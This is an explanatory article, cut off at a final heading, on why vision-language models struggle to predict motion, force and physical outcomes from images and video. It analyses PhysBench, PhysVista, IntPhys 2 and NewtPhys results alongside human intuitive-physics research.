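# Why vision-language models recognise scenes but fail at motion and force: the evidence on missing physical priors

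## What does it take to predict motion and force from an image or a video?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way when a user uploads a picture. VLMs name objects, read signs and describe scenes well. They do worse on questions about how something moves, what force acts on it or what will happen next. PhysBench, a 2025 benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with an answer key), measured this gap, and researchers disagree about its cause. The models may misperceive the scene. They may lack expectations about the physical world, or follow them too readily. Information may get lost between the model's visual and language parts, or the model may have everything it needs and still fail to compute the outcome.

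To judge between these explanations, the reader needs to know something about what a VLM receives when a user gives it a video and what answering a question about force requires.

### What reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). A projector converts these vectors into a form that a language model accepts. The language model, trained on large amounts of text, writes the answer. The details below come from open models because the makers of the strongest video models keep their designs closed (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Molmo2*).

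A video first becomes a series of stills. Molmo2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, takes two frames per second, normally up to 128 frames. When a video runs longer than 64 seconds, the software spreads the 128 frames evenly over it, so a ten-minute video yields one frame about every 4.7 seconds. The encoder divides each frame into small patches and produces a vector for each patch. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the projector then merges each square of four neighbouring vectors into one visual token, which the language model handles much as it handles a piece of a word (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The system also writes the time of each group of frames into the input as ordinary text, in seconds, and any calculation of speed needs those times.

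Many encoders process one image at a time. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, describes this approach as needing little compute and capturing meaning well, but the approach leaves later parts of the system to handle time. Merging tokens to save space can also erase small objects and short events. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) compares projectors that average the vectors over time with projectors that average only over space. Averaging over time discards much of the order of events, and no language model can restore it.

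Training also puts little emphasis on motion. The Qwen Team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. It then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens, including a small amount of video, and added more video in later stages. Throughout such training, a model is usually scored on how well it predicts text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) explains that even "native multimodal" models, which learn from text and images together from the start, are typically scored only on predicting text tokens. A model can therefore get full marks for the caption "a ball rolls off a table" whether or not its vectors encode the ball's speed.

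Not all VLMs follow the three-part recipe. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) call the best way to encode images an open question. They say most developers start from a pretrained encoder, some train one from scratch along with the language model, and some use no encoder. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3 among the models with an encoder trained from scratch. So an explanation such as "the encoder only learned to label still pictures" may fit some VLMs but not others.

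### From positions to forces

Kinematics describes motion in terms of position, velocity and acceleration, while dynamics explains its causes in terms of forces, masses and contacts. In benchmarks, "dynamics" is also a loose term for any physical event that unfolds over time. Newton's second law connects kinematics and dynamics, since the net force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration (F = ma).

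Take a block that slides along a level table. In three frames, one second apart, it is at 0 m, 0.9 m and 1.6 m. It covers 0.9 m in the first second and 0.7 m in the next, so its average velocity drops from 0.9 to 0.7 m/s and its acceleration is −0.2 m/s². The finite-difference formula does this in one step, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the positions and Δt for the time between frames:

a ≈ (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt² = (1.6 − 1.8 + 0) / 1² = −0.2 m/s²

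If the block has a mass of 2 kg, the net force on it is 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4 N. The minus sign means the force points against the motion, as friction does.

A single frame can show a block's position but not its velocity, since the block could be at rest or moving either way. Two frames and the time between them give an average velocity. Estimating acceleration takes at least three frames and precise positions. Suppose the block is at 0, 0.9 and 1.6 m in frames one second apart, and a model places it 5 cm too far along in the first and last frames and 5 cm short in the middle one. The estimated positions are then 0.05, 0.85 and 1.65 m. Both velocities come out as 0.8 m/s, close to the true 0.9 and 0.7 m/s, but the calculated acceleration is zero instead of -0.2 m/s². The frames must also be close enough together in time, because at one frame per second a cup can fall from a table to the floor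 between two frames.

Predicting motion in metres also requires a scale, because a video contains only pixels. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of numerical questions about moving objects, gives one real-world quantity in each question, such as the length of an object. If a block is 0.2 m long and spans 20 pixels, each pixel stands for 0.01 m, and the same factor converts velocities and accelerations. This works for a fixed camera and an object that stays at the same distance from it. For movement towards or away from the camera, *QuantiPhy* also provides depth information.

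Mass is not visible. A 20 kg block could follow the same path as the 2 kg block, with a net force of −4 N instead of −0.4 N, so more frames would not help. If friction alone slows the block, the path does reveal how slippery the table is (the coefficient of friction is 0.2 divided by 9.8, or about 0.02), but the mass cancels out of that calculation. The mass has to come from the question, from knowledge of what such blocks usually weigh, or from an interaction with something else. In a collision between two objects, the ratio of their masses is the inverse of the ratio of their changes in velocity. People can use such evidence, according to research reviewed in *Rolling Motion Along an Incline*. *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that infers mass and friction from video by trying out values in a physics engine, software that computes how objects move.

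Even a correct net force does not determine which individual forces act on an object. A block moving at constant velocity has zero net force, yet a hand may be pushing it against equal friction. Identifying these forces requires knowledge of contacts and materials as well as arithmetic.

Forward simulation predicts an outcome by stepping a model of the scene through time. If the block's acceleration stays at −0.2 m/s², it covers 0.5 m in the next second, then 0.3 m, then 0.1 m, and comes to rest at 2.5 m. One more step of the same arithmetic would send the block backwards to 2.4 m. Real friction stops a block but does not push it back, so a system that doesn't account for this will predict the wrong motion even if its arithmetic is correct.

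### Three meanings of "physical prior"

A common diagnosis is that VLMs lack "physical priors". In statistics, a prior is what one believes before seeing the evidence, but writers on VLMs use the word in several senses. In QuantiPhy, a "physical prior" is the number stated in the question. Three other senses matter for explaining the failures, and they lead to different predictions about a model's errors.

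*Physical knowledge* is the facts and regularities about the physical world that a model has learned from its training data, such as the fact that friction stops a sliding block without reversing it. A model without this knowledge should fail even when the question fully describes the scene in words. Its errors should be more common on phenomena that are rare in the training data, and training on more data about those phenomena should reduce them.

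*Built-in structure* means physical assumptions fixed in advance by a model's design or training objective. The design might track persistent objects, or the objective might be to predict future states. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used such an objective in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, training a language model to predict the next visual token of a video without captions. Their frames are five seconds apart, too far apart to capture most falls and collisions. A model without built-in structure might recite Newton's laws correctly and still confuse two identical blocks that pass behind a screen. Its errors should grow with the number of objects and with how far ahead it has to predict.

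A *default expectation* is the answer a model tends towards before using the visual evidence. Sliding blocks usually slow down, so "it slows down" is a good default. If the default is too strong, the model does well on ordinary videos but errs consistently in one direction on unusual ones, for example when a hidden magnet makes the block speed up. A model with no default would not favour an ordinary event over an impossible one. Li and colleagues test for overly strong defaults by changing the block length given in the question while keeping the video the same. If the stated length is five times as large, every length in the scene grows by the same factor, and the correct acceleration becomes −1.0 m/s². A model that relies on how blocks usually move will give nearly the same answer as before.

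"VLMs lack physical priors" and "VLMs rely too much on their priors" can therefore both be true, if the first statement is about structure and the second about defaults. The predictions also overlap, because a model that cannot make out the motion has only its default to rely on. A lean towards the usual answer may be a symptom of poor perception, so it does not by itself prove that the default is too strong.

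### How people judge motion

People make such judgements quickly and without formal calculation, an ability psychologists call intuitive physics. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that the mind makes these judgements by simulation. On this account, a person forms a rough three-dimensional model of the scene and runs it forward several times, varying the positions and forces slightly each time because perception is uncertain. The judgement summarises the outcomes of these runs.

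In Battaglia and colleagues' first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated whether each would fall. The average ratings correlated at 0.92 with a simulation that included uncertainty, but only at 0.64 with an exact simulation. People agreed with the exact physics 66% of the time. They rated one tower that barely stands as among the least stable, and the uncertain simulation makes the same mistake. The researchers chose the amount of uncertainty to fit these ratings, which inflates the 0.92. But they kept the same values when they asked other people which way a tower would fall, and the simulation's predictions still came within 45 degrees of the average answer for 89% of the towers.

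They also treated mass as something that cannot be observed directly. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and colour showed which were heavier, people took the difference into account. A simulation that ignored mass matched their ratings less well than one that included it (0.63 against 0.80). Formulas based on visible features, such as a tower's height, also matched less well. Psychologists still disagree, however, and some give simple rules of thumb a larger role.

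People also make systematic errors when they predict motion. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University showed 47 students diagrams of balls on curved paths and asked how each ball would move once nothing forced it to curve. The correct answer is always a straight line. *Naive physics*, a 1980 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that 33% of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, and 51% did for a spiral tube. Some explained that the tube gives the ball a curving "momentum" that gradually wears off. *Intuitive Physics*, McCloskey's 1983 article in Scientific American, likened such beliefs to a theory of motion from the three centuries before Newton.

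Battaglia and colleagues answer that people do far better with concrete, moving scenes than with diagrams, and that most participants in the early studies were right. The second point does not hold for the spiral tube, but other experiments support the first, so comparisons between people who watched a moving scene and a model that received a few stills need care. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces some errors of language models to missing abilities and others to human biases in the training text. A VLM that draws the curved path may have learned a popular false belief about physics from that text, in which case the error does not come from a missing ability.

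### How the tests work

Benchmarks use a few formats for these questions, and a score means little unless compared with the score expected from guessing. The sliding block, which comes to rest at 2.5 m, can illustrate each format.

| Format | Example | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which of these four accelerations is correct? | 25% with four options |
| Yes/no prediction | Will the block hit the wall? | 50% if both answers are equally common |
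| Minimal pair | Will it hit a wall at 2.4 m? And a wall at 2.6 m? | 50% per item, 25% if both must be right |
| Violation of expectation | Which clip is possible: the block stops, or the block vanishes? | 50% |
| Numerical answer | What is the acceleration of the block? | No fixed level |

Most physics benchmarks for VLMs, including PhysBench, use question answering, usually multiple choice. This format is easy to score but vulnerable to language shortcuts, which are cues in the wording of a question or its options that let a model answer without using the image or video. Where these shortcuts exist, a model can score above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options without using any visual input.

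A minimal pair consists of two items that differ in one detail and have opposite correct answers. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the single items right but none of the pairs, so scoring by pairs reveals when a model gives the same answer regardless of the input. Violation-of-expectation tests measure whether a system can tell a possible event from an impossible one. They come from studies of infants, in which researchers treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. Researchers can ask a VLM in words whether an event is possible. With a model that predicts video, they can measure how far its prediction is from what the clip shows.

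QuantiPhy gives partial credit for numerical answers. It compares each answer's relative error with ten tolerances, from 90% down to 5%, and the score is the fraction of tolerances met. For the block, an answer of −0.25 m/s² is off by 25%, so it meets seven of the ten and scores 0.7. An answer of zero acceleration meets none and scores 0. A sensible guess based on typical speeds and sizes can still score above zero, so the useful baseline is a model's score on the same questions with the video removed.

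Human scores are not a simple upper limit either. On QuantiPhy, people averaged 55.6 out of 100, partly because they had to estimate by eye what software could measure in pixels. Two systems can also reach the same score in different ways. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Physion, a set of simulated clips that stop early, where the task is to predict whether two objects will touch. People were right 74.2% of the time. V-JEPA2, a video encoder and not a full VLM, reached 73.2% with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read an answer from a model's internal vectors. Yet its answers differed from the human majority on 26.4% of the clips, while two random halves of the human group differed from each other on only 4.8%.

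## What did PhysBench test, and what did it find?

Chow, Mao and colleagues (2025) built *PhysBench* to measure how well VLMs understand the physical world, because engineers want to use these models to control robots. In their conference slides, they point to robots in earlier research that misjudged how to handle an object, used too much force or threw badly. Existing tests did little to explain such failures. Ordinary visual question answering tests whether a model can tell what a picture shows. Physics tests mostly used either simple shapes, such as colliding spheres and cubes, or only a few kinds of task.

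### The questions

PhysBench has 10,002 multiple-choice questions about images and videos. Each has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. According to the *PhysBench* project page, the researchers chose these questions from a larger set of 100,000 for being more challenging and more varied, so the scores describe performance on deliberately hard questions. The researchers do not publish the answers, which makes it less likely that a model has learned them in training, though a model could still guess some answers from the wording alone.

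Human annotators wrote the questions. For the visual material, Chow and colleagues count 57,859 figures from the web, 10,378 collected images and 3,340 collected videos. They also list 687 three-dimensional models and 470 lighting environments, which are typically used to render artificial scenes. Whoever builds a rendered scene knows exactly where the lamp stands and how the camera moves, so they do not have to estimate the correct answer from the picture.

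The questions fall into four domains with 19 subclasses. *Object properties* covers attributes such as mass, friction and elasticity. *Object relationships* covers where objects are and how they move, including their speed, so a question about which of two cars is faster would belong here. *Scene understanding* covers the surroundings, such as the light, the camera's viewpoint and the temperature. *Dynamics* covers events such as collisions, throws, flowing liquids and explosions. The term has a loose sense here, and a question in this domain need not mention a force.

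Two made-up examples show what dynamics questions can require. In the first, three frames show a ball thrown to the right. The ball rises from each frame to the next, but only slightly between the last two. The question is whether it will keep climbing, hang in the air, drop straight down, or soon fall while still moving to the right. Answering requires a careful comparison of the frames. In the second, a video stops just before a rolling billiard ball hits an identical ball head-on, and the question is which ball moves faster afterwards. The answer is the struck ball, because the rolling ball passes on nearly all of its motion. This scene is easy to make out, and the hard part is knowing what happens in a collision.

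General VLMs, which accept several images, receive selected video frames in sequence and answer all 10,002 questions. For some other models, the researchers merge the frames into a single picture, which shrinks each frame and makes small movements harder to detect. Single-image models and video models also skip the 1,903 questions that mix pictures into the text, leaving 8,099. Their scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those of general VLMs.

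### The scores

Chow and colleagues tested 75 VLMs, and most scored around 40%. The best model in the main results, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 49.49%, while people scored 95.87%. In further results from December 2024, OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored highest at 55.11%. Closed models generally did better than open ones. All these results are for models from 2024 or earlier.

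A score of 49.49% does not mean that GPT-4o knew half the answers. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It gets a quarter of its guesses right, so

score = k + (1 − k) / 4, which gives k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

For GPT-4o, k is about 0.33. The calculation is rough, because a model can also rule out one or two options and guess among the rest, but it makes the domains easier to compare.

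| Domain | GPT-4o's score | Share known, if the rest is guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Object properties | 56.91% | 43% |
| Object relationships | 64.80% | 53% |
| Scene understanding | 30.15% | 7% |
| Dynamics | 46.99% | 29% |
| All questions | 49.49% | 33% |

GPT-4o's weakest domain was scene understanding, where it scored far lower than on dynamics. Within that domain, it answered 91.18% of the temperature questions correctly, but only 32.67% of those on light and 22.05% of those on viewpoint, the last slightly worse than guessing. There must be few temperature questions, because the domain's average is close to the light and viewpoint scores.

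Many of the questions in this domain involve change over time, such as a moving camera or light. When a camera turns right, everything in the picture slides left. A model has to notice the shift between frames and attribute it to the camera instead of the objects. GPT-4o's score of 22% looks more like guessing than like detecting the shift but consistently mixing up the two directions, which should have produced a far lower score on such questions.

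These questions involve motion but hardly any force. Recognising that a camera has turned doesn't require knowledge of friction or gravity. Light questions can require some physical knowledge, such as the fact that a shadow falls on the side away from the lamp, but this is simple compared with predicting a collision. GPT-4o's lowest scores are therefore stronger evidence of trouble comparing frames than of missing knowledge about physics.

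GPT-4o's best domain was object relationships, which includes movement and speed, where it scored 64.80%. This does not fit a simple contrast between good recognition and poor motion understanding either. However, the domain also includes questions about where objects are, and good results on those may hide weaker ones on movement.

### The case for missing knowledge

Chow and colleagues attribute the low scores to the VLMs' training data, most of which describes what is visible and leaves out the physics. They give the example of a video of a man throwing a ball. Its description mentions the man's red vest, a girl in a pink outfit, and a ball "drawing a curve", but omits what they call the "physical world prior": the ball's horizontal speed stays roughly constant, while its vertical speed falls to zero and then increases again.

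A worked example makes the omission concrete. Suppose the ball leaves the hand at 3 m/s sideways and 4.9 m/s upwards. In three frames half a second apart, it is 0, 1.5 and 3 m along, at heights of 0, 1.225 and 0 m. The equal steps sideways show a constant horizontal speed, and the finite-difference formula gives the vertical acceleration:

a ≈ (0 − 2 × 1.225 + 0) / 0.5² = −9.8 m/s²

This is the acceleration due to gravity, and a model can predict every word of the description without it.

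In this example, "prior" means physical knowledge. Chow and colleagues also write that VLMs lack "embedded physical priors", a phrase that could refer to built-in structure. Their experiments mostly concern physical knowledge. They vary model size, training data and the examples a model receives, but they do not compare two VLMs that differ only in built-in structure, such as a mechanism for tracking objects.

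#### Weak correlation with other tests

The researchers first checked whether PhysBench measures something that ordinary tests miss. They compared models' scores in its four domains with their scores on 15 other vision-language benchmarks. PhysBench scores correlated only weakly with scores on ordinary visual question answering, which suggests that skill at describing pictures does not carry over to PhysBench.

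This comparison rests on only 10 models. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.9. The researchers also name two different benchmarks as the closest match. On the *PhysBench* project page, which summarises an earlier round with 39 models, they name MMMU, a set of university-level questions that require complex reasoning. In the paper, they name POPE, which tests whether models can tell if a given object is in a picture. Resembling MMMU would suggest that PhysBench largely tests reasoning, and resembling POPE that it largely tests perception.

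Even a reliably weak correlation would show only that PhysBench requires something different, which could be knowledge of physics or the ability to compare several frames.

#### Little gain from size, data or frames

PhysBench tested whether VLMs struggle merely because they are too small or too lightly trained. It compared larger and smaller models trained on the same amount of data, and models of the same size trained on different amounts. It also varied the number of video frames. None of these changes brought consistent gains, and the researchers concluded that understanding of the physical world does not scale with model size, data or frames.

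In December 2024, Chow and colleagues saw clear gains among models with 26 billion parameters or more (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). Their earlier finding that scores stayed flat as models grew may therefore hold only for smaller models. These gains do not show what the smaller models lacked, since a larger model may have learned more facts, be better at reasoning and use its visual input better.

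To test the effect of more data, Chow and colleagues compared three open models, with LLaVA as the starting point. VILA adds web pages that mix text and images, plus more question-and-answer examples, while PLLaVA adds video. Nobody chose this material to teach physics. If captions leave out how the ball's speed changes, more captions of the same kind will not supply it, so the missing-knowledge explanation predicts the lack of improvement. The poor-perception explanation predicts it too, provided that the extra data does not teach the vision encoder to pass on more precise positions.

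The result for frames is harder to interpret. Closely spaced frames should make speeds and accelerations easier to estimate. A model might gain little from them because it has not learned how thrown balls move, or because it cannot combine information across frames. A handful of frames may also already contain what most of the questions require.

#### Rare words in the training data

The researchers write on the *PhysBench* project page that they were "perplexed" when more data did not help. They then examined the training data of LLaVA-1.5, VILA-1.5 and PLLaVA-1.5 and found that words common in PhysBench questions rarely appeared in it.

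However, word counts are weak evidence of what a model knows. A caption can describe a collision without using the word "collision", and thousands of uses of the word "friction" may not teach a model what friction does to a particular block. The count also covers only the visual training data, and the language model inside a VLM has usually already been trained on plenty of text about physics. Such a model may be able to state the laws of motion but not connect them to pixels. In that case, it would lack paired examples of physical events and correct descriptions of them, which is a narrower gap than a general lack of physical knowledge. The training data of GPT-4o and other closed models is not public, so the count cannot directly explain their errors.

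#### Learning from a similar example

The researchers also tried to supply the missing knowledge. They paired each of 200 PhysBench questions with a similar example, then either put the example in the model's prompt (in-context learning) or used the examples to train the model further (fine-tuning). Performance improved, and they concluded that VLMs can transfer physical knowledge to some extent. In their view, this suggests that its absence from the original training data was a significant factor in the low scores.

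This argument for the diagnosis comes closer than the others to testing it, because the missing-knowledge explanation predicts such a gain. But a similar example provides more than knowledge of physics. For the throw question, a solved example with a different ball would show that the correct option is the one in which the ball falls while still moving sideways. A model could reuse that answer without understanding why it is correct. The example would also show how to interpret the question and which part of the picture matters. Fine-tuning may also improve how the model reads visual details.

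A fairer test would add a comparison group with examples in the same format but about unrelated physics. If those examples helped just as much, the gain would have little to do with physical knowledge. The sample of 200 questions is also small, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

### What went wrong in individual answers

To examine why models answered wrongly, the researchers selected 500 questions at random and obtained explanations from GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-1.5-flash and Phi-3V, a small open model from Microsoft. Experts then sorted the wrong answers into six categories by root cause: the model had misperceived the scene, reasoned badly, lacked knowledge, declined to answer or ignored the instructions, or the benchmark's answer key was wrong.

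| Root cause | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-flash | Phi-3V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 37% | 40% | 45% |
| Lack of knowledge | 34% | 35% | 23% |
| All other categories | 29% | 25% | 32% |

Perception errors are the most common type for all three models. For Phi-3V, they lead missing knowledge by 22 percentage points, which is too much to be due to chance in which questions the researchers drew. The lead is only 3 points for GPT-4o and 5 points for Gemini-1.5-flash. Gaps this small could easily arise by chance even if each model had got all 500 questions wrong, so perception errors and missing knowledge are best treated as about equally common for these two models.

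The method can also overcount or undercount errors. It assigns each wrong answer one root cause, so when a model misreads the scene, the answer is labelled a "perception error" whether or not the model knows the relevant physics. This may be why Phi-3V has the smallest share of knowledge errors. A small model is unlikely to know more physics than GPT-4o, but if it misreads more scenes, fewer of its knowledge gaps will be recorded.

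Other perception errors may start with an expectation. Suppose a model answers that the thrown ball keeps climbing, and explains that the ball is "moving upwards quickly" in the last frame. An expert would reasonably call this a perception error, but the model may have started with a default expectation that the ball keeps climbing and then produced a description to match. A model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, so the experts could classify the explanation but could not check whether it gave the real cause.

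Chow and colleagues name both a lack of physical knowledge and wrong perception as major sources of error, and their proposed remedy, PhysAgent, supplies both stored physical knowledge and specialist vision models. Their wording is not entirely consistent. On the *PhysBench* project page, they attribute most errors to gaps in perception and knowledge, then single out knowledge and reasoning as key contributors. They offer missing knowledge and missing priors only as a "likely" reason for the low scores. Citing PhysBench as proof that VLMs fail because they lack physical priors, rather than because they misperceive the scene, therefore goes further than the researchers did.

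One way to separate the two causes is to replace the pictures with a complete and accurate description. A model that lacks the physical knowledge should still get the question wrong. If the model now answers correctly, the problem lies in getting the information out of the pictures or in using it.

The researchers came closest to this when they compared prompting methods. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference. Asking them to describe the scene first lowered their scores, and the researchers call the results of relying on language alone "catastrophic". They conclude that the questions require a deeper understanding of the images and videos than descriptive prompts provide. This fits the example of the thrown ball, where an ordinary description omits the changing speed. However, the comparison does not show whether the models would have known the physics, because a model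 that works from its own description is also limited by whatever it misread or left out.

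## How large is the gap in the models of 2026?

Newer models do better on PhysBench than the 2024 models that Chow and colleagues tested, but people are still far ahead. *OmniFysics* (February 2026), a paper on a small model trained for physical tasks, reports scores of 64.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 56.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45.4% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Corrected for guessing as before, GPT-5 scores about 53%, against 33% for GPT-4o and 94% for people. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 series, so the best score today is probably higher.

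### Where PhysBench scores have risen

An overall score does not show which questions a model can answer. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results for two sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 52.9% overall, close to the 52.1% in *OmniFysics*, so the two groups seem to have run the test in much the same way. The table compares these results with GPT-4o's. The row for the other domains is calculated from the overall score and the number of questions in each domain.

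| PhysBench questions | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.5% | 52.9% | 60.9% |
| Dynamics | 47.0% | 44.4% | 48.7% |
| The other three domains together | 50.6% | 56.6% | 66.1% |

Qwen3-VL-32B beats GPT-4o by 11 points overall but by less than 2 on dynamics. Nearly all of its lead comes from object properties, object relationships and scene understanding. GPT-5's improvement may be spread differently across these categories, but *OmniFysics* gives only its total score.

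The results for finer categories only partly support the idea that VLMs are bad at motion. Qwen3-VL-32B answers 83.5% of the questions labelled "motion" correctly, but only 47.1% of those on throwing and 46.0% of those on collisions. Hu and colleagues list motion as a part of dynamics, but that cannot be right, because the model would then have about 1,197 correct answers on motion and another 492 on throws and collisions, more than the roughly 1,428 it has in the whole dynamics domain. The motion questions presumably belong to object relationships, where Chow and colleagues put movement and speed. If so, the model can usually tell how something moved but struggles with the effects of a throw or a collision. However, the smaller Qwen3-VL scores only 54.7% on motion, and a 29-point difference between two sizes of one model should be retested before anyone relies on it.

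Hu and colleagues also group the questions by the ability they test. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answers 82.9% of the identification questions and 42.2% of the prediction questions.

### Following motion and predicting it

The same split appears in more recent models. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October, tested 16 VLMs, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. The clips include real recordings and AI-generated video. Most tasks are multiple choice, and the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video.

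In the prediction task, a model sees the early part of a clip and chooses what happens next. The withheld part shows the correct answer. The wrong options can be very close to the right one. For the sliding block, one option might be that it stops just before a mark on the table, and another that it stops exactly on the mark. In the counterfactual task, the model must give the new outcome after a condition changes, such as when a cobbled road replaces an icy surface.

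| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene and its layout | 85.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| Give the relative size of two objects as a ratio | 43.3% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Name the camera's movement | 38.5% | 74.0% | 47.5% | 69.5% |
| Put shuffled frames in order | 41.3% | 82.7% | 52.0% | 90.7% |
| Explain the physical mechanism | 56.8% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
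| Predict what happens next | 48.1% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 58.5% |
| Predict under a changed condition | 33.6% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 49.6% |

Within one model generation, both companies made large gains on camera movement and frame order. Both tasks require comparing frames, which seemed to give GPT-4o the most trouble on PhysBench. Prediction improved much less. GPT-6 Sol does no better on it than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 5.5's 10-point gain could be luck, because the task has only 135 questions and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

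These models are good at identifying what is in a video and what kind of event it shows, but weak when the answer depends on an amount. The contrast between static and moving content no longer describes them well, because they order frames about as reliably as they describe a layout, and they do badly on relative size, which doesn't require motion. Weakness with amounts could also explain part of the prediction result. A model that estimates sizes and distances poorly will have trouble predicting whether an object stops before a mark or on it, even if it has learned that friction slows things down. The frame-order scores fit this description too, since a model can often sort four frames by how events usually unfold, without estimating a speed.

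Peng and colleagues had people check the questions but report no human score for the tasks, so we don't know how far 47% or 59% is from what a person would score on the same closely matched options.

Other tests also show that recent models are strong on static content, with exceptions. The DeepCybo Team's *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) includes scores for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The three models score between 81% and 90% on BLINK and CV-Bench, which cover basic visual recognition and spatial judgments. They score between 50% and 57% on ViewSpatial-Bench, which covers spatial relations from different viewpoints.

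### Telling possible events from impossible ones

Violation-of-expectation tests require less of a model than prediction questions, which it must answer with a specific outcome. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), developed at Meta, is such a test, made from 1,416 computer-generated videos with realistic light, shadows and textures. It covers four principles that infants grasp early: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and do not pass through each other.

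The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without bricks in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The ball should change course if the bricks are there and roll straight on if they are not, so each motion and each setting appears in one possible video and one impossible one. Recognising the ball, the bricks or the scenery doesn't help a model unless it relates the ball's motion to the bricks.

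The majority vote of three human raters was correct for 96.4% of the videos in the main set. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best VLM in the study, reached 55.6%, and GPT-4o reached 53.8%, where guessing gives 50%. These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different prompts and numbers of frames and kept the best result. On the simplest scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 64.4%.

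Gemini 2.5 Flash scores only 56.4% on the original IntPhys benchmark, which uses plain scenes with simple shapes, so complicated scenery does not explain the low scores. V-JEPA, an encoder that learns by predicting missing parts of a video, scores 98.3% on the same benchmark when judged by its prediction errors. On IntPhys 2, however, V-JEPA drops to 53.8% and its successor V-JEPA 2 reaches 57.5%, so training a model to predict video does not guarantee a high score either. The IntPhys 2 videos hide objects for longer, and some use a moving camera, which makes the test depend more on memory. A model that does not retain an obstacle's position cannot detect that a ball has rolled through it.

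The VLMs tested in IntPhys 2 date from 2025 or earlier. PhysVista tests newer ones on related tasks, and the results depend heavily on how the question is put. When a generated video contains a violation and the options offer ways to correct it, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 choose correctly in 88% and 87% of cases. When asked which of two videos is more plausible, they are right in only 54% and 57%, partly because some pairs consist of two real videos, where neither is more plausible, and models tend to pick one anyway. They also have difficulty identifying when a violation happens, and the intervals they give overlap with the correct ones by a little over half on average. These models can evidently recognise a violation from a description of it, but they still have difficulty finding one unprompted and locating it to within a few seconds.

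### Forces, materials and deformation

None of these benchmarks checks whether a model can judge a force or the stiffness of an object, because nobody knows the true values in an ordinary video. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this problem by simulating events inside real places. It uses photographs to turn each of 53 scenes and 109 everyday objects into a dense cloud of small coloured blobs, a technique known as 3D Gaussian splatting. A physics simulator then treats the blobs as particles. It drops up to ten objects into a scene, computes how they fall, collide and deform, and records the forces at each point. The resulting videos look real, and the correct answers to many physical questions about them are known.

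The researchers automatically generated 141,000 four-option questions from these records. They tested 54 open VLMs on the full set and two closed ones, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, on a subset of 15,000. The closed models scored highest, with the open InternVL2.5-78B close behind. Most others scored between 25% and 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

NewtPhys gives little evidence of a simple divide between seeing and understanding physics. Models did only slightly worse on mechanics, which covers collisions and other interactions, than on spatial reasoning, and they did better on mechanics than on questions about the viewpoint. They came closest to guessing on permanence, which requires remembering objects that are out of view, and the largest open models, one from each family, averaged 27.2% on it. Low scores on every type of question suggest a shared obstacle. Cavada and colleagues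 point out that the objects are often small and off-centre, unlike in most benchmarks.

The expected contrast does appear in the questions on materials. Models identified an object's material 42.6% of the time, but scored between 23.6% and 34.0% on numerical properties such as density and stiffness. Cavada and colleagues note that naming a material resembles the labelling tasks on which models are extensively trained.

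Some of these numerical questions may be impossible to answer from the video. The researchers vary an object's properties between simulations within a plausible range, so two toys that look identical can differ in density. Stiffness is visible when an object squashes on impact, and models did better on soft objects than on stiff ones. Density hardly affects how an object falls, for the same reason that the sliding block's mass does not affect its path. Almost all models improved when the question included an object's approximate mass, as one would expect if the video did not show it. The researchers have not yet tested people on these questions, so a score near 25% on density is weak evidence of what models lack.

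The models also do not always use what is visible. Cavada and colleagues retested 31 video models after hiding the object that each question was about, and 12 of them improved. These 12 had been answering from associations with the words in the question, and showing the object had apparently made their answers worse.

#### Does general skill carry over?

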